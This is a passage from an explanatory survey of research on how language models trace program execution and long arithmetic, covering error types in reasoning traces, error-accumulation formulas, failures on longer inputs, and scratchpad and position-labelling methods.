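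The fall from 73% to 9% is partly because more traces were perfect, which left fewer flawed ones that could produce a right answer. But the share of flawed traces that led to a right answer also fell, from 19% to 12% to 7%. This may be because a better-trained model depends more on the values it writes, so a mistake more often ruins the answer. The programs it still got wrong may also have been harder, with outputs that are difficult to reach by luck.

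In the two cases that allow a comparison, flawed traces ended in the right answer about as often as direct prediction did (19% against 22.0%, and 12% against 12.3%). This would make sense if the model guessed the answer from the program whenever its trace went wrong. The evidence is only suggestive, because the direct model's score covers all the examples, while the flawed traces probably come from harder ones.

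For most programs, a researcher could check the traces automatically by loading each written state into the Python interpreter, running the next line and comparing the result with what the model wrote. The mismatches would reveal the local and restoration errors. Counting only the errors that the final output depends on would give an estimate to replace the upper limits.

### Where simulated runs first go wrong

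More recent work studies models that explain a program's execution in their own words. These models learned from many kinds of text, not only execution traces, so their errors may differ from those of a model trained like Nye's.

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* tested DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet on 427 Python programs. Of these, 164 came from HumanEval+ and 263 from the medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. Each program had five regular inputs, five edge cases (such as empty lists or very large numbers) and two invalid inputs that should cause an error. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, the programs and the type of input.

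Three of the researchers read the traces behind the wrong outputs and marked the first statement where each trace departed from the real execution. About half of these statements were basic ones, such as assignments and arithmetic updates.

| Programs | Regular inputs | Edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89 of 156 failures | 174 of 348 failures |
| LiveCodeBench | 169 of 347 failures | 314 of 573 failures |

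Basic statements are also the most common kind in most programs, and those inside loops run many times. The counts show where failures happen but not how often each kind of statement fails when it runs. Measuring that would require dividing the errors for each kind by the number of times it ran.

The researchers also assigned each failure a main cause. The totals below combine the counts for all four models, on both regular inputs and edge cases.

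| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Works out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | Runs through a loop in the wrong direction |
| Misreported output | 116 | Reaches `aaayyyaba` but reports `aaayyyaab` |
| Skipped statements | 113 | Leaves out updates inside a loop |
| Missing check | 99 | Treats 2639 as prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misread input | 97 | Mistakes the length of a string |
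| Control flow | 89 | Takes a false condition to be true |
| Built-in functions | 55 | Gives the wrong result for a hash function |
| Hallucination | 34 | Invents large numbers instead of calculating them |

Computation errors account for nearly half of the failures. The paper's summary lists control flow as the next most common cause, but it ranks seventh in the paper's counts. A model can choose every line correctly and still fail because it gets one sum wrong and uses the result in later steps. In the first example, the 9 should have been 8, and this error made later terms of the sequence wrong.

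The 116 misreported outputs are the reverse of a restoration error. The model reaches the right result in its reasoning and then gives a different answer, so a sound trace doesn't guarantee a right answer. These could be copying mistakes, especially with strings like `aaayyyaba`. With HumanEval+ edge cases, they caused 49 of the failures.

An experiment on computation errors indicates how much damage one wrong step does. The researchers took 439 failures caused by these errors, kept the correct part of the reasoning, added the true result of the miscalculated step, and had the model continue. The model then reached the right output in 258 cases, so it could apparently do the rest of the reasoning once it had the right value. In the other cases, it sometimes failed to use the new value, made another mistake, or had already misunderstood a loop or branch.

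The researchers read only the traces that led to wrong outputs, so their analysis doesn't show how often traces with right outputs contain wrong steps. Regular inputs and edge cases together produced 1,424 wrong outputs and about 15,700 right ones. If one in ten of the traces with right outputs contained a mistake, more flawed traces would have right outputs than wrong ones. The types of error could also differ, since mistakes that rarely affect the output would mostly be missing from the traces the researchers read.

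In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) try to catch right answers given without understanding the program by asking a second question about it. They gave 13 models 445 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the model first predicts which lines run for a given input, then changes the input so that the program takes a branch it didn't take before. Doing well on one task often didn't mean doing well on both together, and larger models or those trained for reasoning were not always better.

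A model could fail the second task even if it can execute the program. Finding an input that reaches a particular branch means working backwards, which may be hard even for a person who can follow a program line by line. Errors can also go unnoticed in the first task, because it covers only which lines run. A loop that runs three times uses the same lines as one that runs four times, so a model can lose count, end up with the wrong values and still get full marks.

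## Numbers and programs longer than those in training

A model that adds three-digit numbers almost perfectly can fail on four-digit numbers for two reasons. It may run the right procedure but have more chances to make an error, in which case accuracy falls gradually as the input grows. Or it may have learned a procedure that works only at the lengths in its training data, such as a loop that always runs three times, in which case it can fail completely at the first new length.

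### How slips add up

If each step of a trace is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never recovers from a mistake, a trace of n steps is entirely correct with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 10-step trace is correct about 90% of the time and a 100-step trace about 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same formula for the length. A model can complete about H steps with success rate s, where

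H = ln s / ln p

If errors at each step are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. That rises to 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and about 6,930 at 99.99%. Because cutting the error rate to a tenth allows about ten times as many steps, two models with similar accuracy on short problems can differ greatly on long ones.

Dziri and colleagues prove two propositions about how errors build up. One concerns calculations with n separate parts, such as multiplying a number by each digit of an n-digit number and then adding the shifted products. The proof assumes that the model gets each part wrong with probability ε, that these errors are independent, and that it combines the parts perfectly. It also assumes that different sets of parts rarely combine to the same answer. If kₙ is an upper limit on the chance that a wrong set still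 gives the right answer, then

P(right answer) < (1 − ε)ⁿ + kₙ(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)

For multiplication, kₙ shrinks exponentially as n grows, so accuracy tends to zero. The assumption of perfect addition favors the model, which got all six products right in Kasliwal's printed trace for 983 × 43 but added them incorrectly.

The other proposition concerns a chain in which each result feeds the next step, such as the carries in a single-digit multiplication. Here ε is the chance of a slip from a right value, and c is the highest chance of getting back to the right value from a wrong one. If ε + c is less than 1, the recurrence given earlier for the accuracy sₙ leads to

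sₙ ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − ε − c/(c + ε))

The main text of the paper misstates both results. It says the probability of an error "decreases" exponentially with n, but the proofs in the appendix show that it increases. It also leaves the first term, c/(c + ε), out of the bound for the chain. Without that term, failure would become certain on long inputs even for a model that often corrects itself.

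Recovery makes a large difference. With an error rate per step (ε) of 1% and no recovery, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 0.004% of the time. If the model returns to the right value 1% of the time after each wrong step, the success rate approaches 50% as the chain gets longer, and if it does so 9% of the time, the rate approaches 90%.

Dziri and colleagues expect c to be tiny because they consider only lucky recoveries, in which a wrong input happens to lead to the right output. Such recoveries are rare if a model's errors are spread evenly over many possible outputs. But a model can also reread the question and redo its work. GPT-4 still reached the right answer in most of the tests where Yee and colleagues inserted an error. The proposition therefore fits a small network trained only on correct traces much better than it fits a model that checks its own reasoning.

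Both propositions also assume a fixed ε and describe behavior as n grows without limit, so they don't imply poor accuracy at any particular length. With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, a model would be more likely than not to complete a trace of several thousand steps correctly, and ordinary long multiplication needs far fewer steps than that.

### One digit too many

In Kasliwal's addition results, the standard network at the last checkpoint got 510 of 514 sums of up to three digits right (99.2%), but none of the 486 four-digit test sums. The formula gives a much higher accuracy for the four-digit sums. If a three-digit sum takes three equally reliable steps and a four-digit sum takes four, accuracy should be about 99.0%, or 481 of 486. Even if the extra digit doubled the number of steps, accuracy should still be about 98%.

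For slips alone to produce that score, the network would have to get each of the four steps right less than about 28% of the time. It would have to become drastically worse at adding a column just because the sum had one more column. It would then make little sense to say that the network was running the same procedure for longer.

Subtraction accuracy fell almost as far, from 514 of 517 correct to 8 of 483. Ignoring the thousands digits would not explain this drop. The test numbers ran from 1,000 to 4,999, so about a quarter of the pairs should have shared a thousands digit, and a network that correctly subtracted only the last three digits would have got those right.

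Kasliwal attributes the collapse to the network's position encoding and attention, which had adapted to sums of up to three digits, but says the tokenizer may also be a cause. GPT-2's vocabulary splits four-digit numbers irregularly, so the network may receive 482 as one token and 4826 as two tokens that don't line up with those of the other number. The network could have learned to add hundreds of separate tokens without learning much about the digits inside them.

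The network can use four-digit numbers with this tokenizer, since at an earlier checkpoint it could usually divide numbers of up to five digits by a single digit. But it had trained on other divisions of the same kind, so the tokenizer could still contribute to the failure on new lengths. Retraining with one token per digit would show how much of the failure comes from the tokenizer.

Lee and colleagues' experiments come close to that test. Their network had about as many parameters as Kasliwal's, excluding those for Kasliwal's vocabulary, and it read one character per token. Still, a network trained on plain sums of up to seven digits couldn't add eight-digit numbers, and one trained on binary numbers of up to ten digits couldn't add eleven-digit ones.

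When Lee and colleagues removed every sum with a two-digit number from the training data, leaving 7,655 examples with one-digit or three-digit numbers, the reverse-format network could no longer add two-digit numbers. Accumulated errors can't explain this, because a two-digit sum has fewer columns than the three-digit sums the network had learned.

Their detailed scratchpad didn't solve the problem either, but it shows where the procedure fails. The table gives the results for 8465 + 3541 = 12006 with a network trained on numbers of up to three digits. In the later rows, the researchers supplied more of the correct trace.

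| What the prompt supplied | What the network did | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Copied the numbers as 846 and 351 | 1197 |
| Both numbers as lists of four digits | Dropped the last digit of each list | 1200 |
| The lists and the ones column | Skipped the tens column | 1196 |
| Every step, ending with the digits 2, 0, 0, 6 and a carry of 1 | Left out one of the zeros | 1206 |

The network added every column correctly once it had chosen the digits. In the first row, it dropped different digits from the two numbers, a 5 from one and a 4 from the other, and then wrote a correct trace for 846 + 351.

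All four answers consist of the final carry and three more digits. For 1946 + 3598, which has no final carry, the network wrote 554 instead of 5544, even though the prompt contained every step of that sum and another four-digit sum worked out in full. It seems to have learned to write three digits after any carry, as nearly all of its training examples required. These few chosen examples show that the network has trouble copying and counting digits, which the scratchpad was supposed to make easy, but they don't show how common each mistake was.

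### Right step, wrong place

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found the same weakness in much larger models with an even simpler task. The model must determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. After each bit, it writes 1 in its scratchpad if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For `1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1`, it writes `1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0`.

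Each step uses the next bit of the input and the last bit of the scratchpad, so there are only four cases to learn. The researchers fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models on strings of up to about 20 bits and tested them on up to 40. The models were nearly perfect at the trained lengths, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer strings.

The models made mistakes early in the trace whenever the whole string was longer than those in training. Accumulated errors don't explain this, because they would have left the first steps as accurate as those of a short string and lowered accuracy only toward the end. Each step was the same as in training, so the longer input must have disrupted how the models found the bits they needed.

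Anil and colleagues tested two simple explanations for why models do badly on strings longer than those in training. A model might never have learned to use distant positions, or it might have learned to stop writing after a certain number of tokens. They added dummy tokens so that every example had the same total length and the relevant input bit was always equally far away. This helped, but the models still did badly on longer strings.

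The researchers then hid the tokens that a step didn't need, which they call distractors. For example, if the input is `1 1 0 1 1` and the model has written `1 0 0`, the next step needs only the fourth input bit, 1, and the last scratchpad bit, 0. When the researchers hid all other tokens in the input and scratchpad, the model handled longer strings perfectly. Distractors in the input did more damage than those in the scratchpad.

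This is strong evidence that the model had trouble finding the right bits, but it isn't a remedy, because the researchers did the searching themselves when they hid the distractors, leaving the model with a table of four cases. A practical method has to help the model find the bits on its own.

The models can also fail on text no longer than their training examples. In a test without a scratchpad, Anil and colleagues used only 30-bit strings and trained the model on those with 10 to 20 ones. The model was perfect in that range and no better than chance outside it. It had probably learned to judge the total number of ones at once, which works for familiar totals, instead of updating a running answer, which would work for any total.

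Accuracy also dropped on Python-like programs longer than those in training, even with a scratchpad that copied each line and added the new value as a comment. Anil and colleagues trained models on programs of three to eight operations on True/False variables and tested them on programs of up to 19. Without a scratchpad, the number of lines affected accuracy less than the length of the longest chain of variables that depended on one another. If that chain was short, accuracy could drop little even when a program had more lines than any in training.

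### Size, settings and worked examples

Nye and colleagues' addition models did somewhat better on new lengths. They were trained on numbers of up to eight digits and tested on numbers of nine and ten. Lee and colleagues report that only the models with more than 100 million parameters succeeded on the longer sums, and Anil and colleagues describe the gains as modest. In Anil and colleagues' own tasks, larger models didn't make scratchpad fine-tuning work on longer problems, so size probably isn't the only reason Nye and colleagues' models succeeded.

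Nye's format may have helped because it drops each pair of digits once the model has added them, so the next pair is always at the right-hand end of the remaining numbers. The parity scratchpad keeps the whole input, so the model has to work out how far it has got. Nye's test also went only two digits beyond the training data, whereas Anil's strings were up to twice as long as those in training.

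Dziri and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3 had no such success with multiplication. It was nearly perfect at the sizes in its training data, which went up to three digits by two, but failed on larger ones. Multiplying four digits by two takes eight single-digit products instead of six, so accumulated errors alone should have lowered accuracy only slightly. The error rate per step must have jumped at the new size. The two propositions assume a constant rate, so they don't explain this failure, which is the paper's most striking result.

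Neural networks sometimes start to generalize long after they have fitted their training data, which is called grokking. Dziri and colleagues looked for it by making 40 passes through the scratchpad data, at a cost of $40,000, but saw no improvement on larger problems. They also could not afford to train on many larger sizes. They estimate that covering every four-digit by two-digit multiplication with a scratchpad would cost about $74,000, and every four-digit by four-digit multiplication about $7.4 million.

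Anil and colleagues trained the same model on the same parity data, without scratchpads, using different learning rates and batch sizes. The resulting models did equally well at the trained lengths but very differently on longer strings. One failed run with untuned settings, like Kasliwal's, is therefore weak evidence that a scratchpad format can never work on inputs longer than those in training.

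Worked examples in the prompt helped with parity. Anil and colleagues rewrote the task as a story in which people either flip a coin or leave it alone. Given a few short solutions, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters could track up to 20 flips with fairly high accuracy. Fine-tuning the model with such examples in the prompt improved it further, and its error rate per step then stayed roughly constant along the trace, which is the case the formula pⁿ describes.

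The coin story also numbers every flip, both in the question and in the solution. The numbers count down, so a model that has just written step (4) can look for the flip marked (3). The strings of bits had no such labels. These labels may account for part of the improvement, but they can't account for all of it, because fine-tuning on the coin story without examples in the prompt made the model worse on long inputs.

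Examples in the prompt didn't help in the same way with program variables. The researchers suggest that the method works only when the original model can already do the task reasonably well. For variables, the model had to learn a new skill through fine-tuning, and that skill again didn't extend to programs longer than those in training.

### Giving corresponding digits the same label

These failures suggest that the way the model finds the tokens it needs should stay as constant from step to step as the calculation does. If each step needs the same few tokens, and the model can find them in the same way at any length, learning one step should be enough to solve longer problems. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* supports this idea for artificial tasks that track a changing state. Its proofs link how far a trained transformer can extend its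 reasoning to how well its attention stays concentrated on the relevant tokens as the text gets longer.

Ordinary position numbers make it difficult to handle longer inputs, even for addition. The table compares them with one possible set of labels based on place-value columns, using the example `128+367=594`, where the answer is written in reverse.

| | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
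| Digits of the two numbers | 8 and 7 | 2 and 6 | 1 and 3 |
| Answer digit | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Ordinary positions of all three digits | 3, 7, 9 | 2, 6, 10 | 1, 5, 11 |
| Labels by column | 5, 5, 5 | 6, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 7 |

With ordinary positions, the answer's ones digit is six places after the matching digit in the first number, the tens digit is eight places after its match, and the hundreds digit is ten. The distance grows with each digit, so longer sums soon require distances that never occurred in training.

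*Position Coupling* (Cho et al., 2024) removes this problem by giving digits in the same column the same label. After writing a digit with label 5, the model attends to the digits with label 6, however far away they are. The labels start at a random number in each training example, so short sums also train the model on high labels. A one-layer transformer trained on sums of up to 30 digits could add numbers of up to 200 digits.

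The model wrote only the answer, in reverse, with no scratchpad. For addition, knowing which digits belong together can therefore matter more than writing down the carry. But the researchers had to supply that knowledge with labels that match up the digits, as columns do on squared paper, and somebody has to work out a suitable arrangement for each new task. Programs are harder to label, because one line may use variables set at very different times, and a loop runs the same line repeatedly.

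### Hiding the earlier steps

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe et al., 2024) proposes an inductive scratchpad, which divides the trace into a series of states. When the model writes a new state, it can attend only to the question and the previous state. Position numbering also restarts with each state, so each one appears to come straight after the question.

For the parity task, the process could look like this, with each state recording the number of bits read and the answer so far:

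1. The model reads the question, `1 1 0 1 1`, and writes the state `1 bit, odd`.
2. It reads the question and `1 bit, odd`, finds the second bit, and writes `2 bits, even`.
3. It reads the question and `2 bits, even`, finds the third bit, and writes `3 bits, even`.
4. It continues in the same way until no bits are left.

The hundredth step then looks much like the second, because the model does not have access to the 98 states before the latest one. It learns one rule for getting from a state to the next and applies it repeatedly. Abbe and colleagues report that, on some arithmetic tasks, models with this kind of scratchpad could handle inputs almost twice as long as those in training.

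Armengol-Estapé and colleagues' dynamic scratchpad kept a simple counter correct for thousands of steps. Its state, too, has to include the current place in the input.

The inductive scratchpad removes old steps but keeps the whole question, and in Anil's tests, irrelevant tokens did more harm in the question than in the scratchpad. This may be why the inductive scratchpad's gains are smaller than those from matching labels. A format can reduce the problem by copying only the unused part of the question into each state, as Nye's does with the remaining digits. The model then has less to read at each step, but longer numbers require more copying, and Lee's network made its mistakes when copying.

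A model may also learn to handle longer inputs from another task. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), Cai and colleagues trained models on short inputs for a main task and longer inputs for a related one, and the models could then handle longer inputs on the main task too. This only works if the tasks are closely enough related. Kasliwal's networks were trained on multiplication and division with four- and five-digit numbers, but still couldn't add numbers of that length.

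### A model's own earlier mistakes

Most large language models have never trained on a fixed scratchpad format, but they can still carry out a long procedure in a conversation. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs 100 five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model has to add the word's number to the running total. Each turn starts from the previous turn's total, so the conversation works much like a scratchpad.

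The models in the main test wrote each total without any reasoning. Nearly all of them got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If every turn were equally hard, that would mean an accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn. The first turn is a poor guide to the others because it only adds a number to 0. The models did almost perfectly when the researchers tested looking up and adding separately. Most of the difficulty came from keeping a running total while looking up the numbers.

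Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on, whereas the formula assumes a constant p. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

When every answer in the history was correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect under the same conditions. But all these models, regardless of size, became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to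 continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

In the terms of Dziri's second proposition, ε rises after the first mistake. This can't reduce the chance of a perfect trace, because a model has no mistakes to imitate until it makes one. Self-conditioning therefore doesn't contribute to the 15-turn limit for Qwen3-32B. Self-conditioning matters when a model could still recover, or when later answers are useful even though an earlier one was wrong.

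Models prompted to reason step by step still became less accurate after a history of mistakes. Asking them to check the previous total first helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on gained almost nothing from checking, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it. Self-correction raises c only if the checking is more reliable than the original work.

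Deleting old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it could read only the most recent totals, which is possible because each step depends only on the latest total. An inductive scratchpad protects a model in much the same way by hiding earlier states.

The Qwen3 reasoning models showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning had trained them to reach right answers rather than continue the text, and the conversation didn't include their reasoning from earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers. These models may therefore avoid the effect by not relying on the written state, whereas scratchpad training teaches models to rely on it.

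### Long runs in reasoning models

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for these lengths, counting each word as one step.

| Model (2025) | Longest list | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
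| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in about 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in about 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in about 540 steps |

All four wrote out reasoning before they answered. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled no more than six words, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, handled over 100. Having Gemma 3 12B answer many times and taking the most common answer used as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning but improved results only slightly.

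The results clearly show that a transformer can follow a simple procedure for thousands of steps, which Dziri's 2023 experiments gave little reason to expect. The exact figures are less precise than they look, because the researchers tested each of the leading models on only 20 to 50 lists. Inferring error rates from these figures also requires assuming that the models added one number at a time and never corrected themselves.

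A long sum is also an easy kind of long calculation because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a model can add them in small groups and combine the results. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices (tables of numbers), where the order does matter and each step takes several multiplications and additions. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but with it they again managed much longer sequences.

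Real programs are less uniform than either test. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 study, GPT-5.6 Sol was much more accurate on the final outputs of short runs than on the whole test, which also included other kinds of questions. Part of that gap could come from errors accumulating over many steps, and part from harder individual steps. To separate these causes, researchers could run the same loop for 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds and record the first wrong state each time. A constant error rate per round would point to accumulated errors, while a sudden rise beyond a certain length would suggest that the model had failed to keep track of its position in the run.
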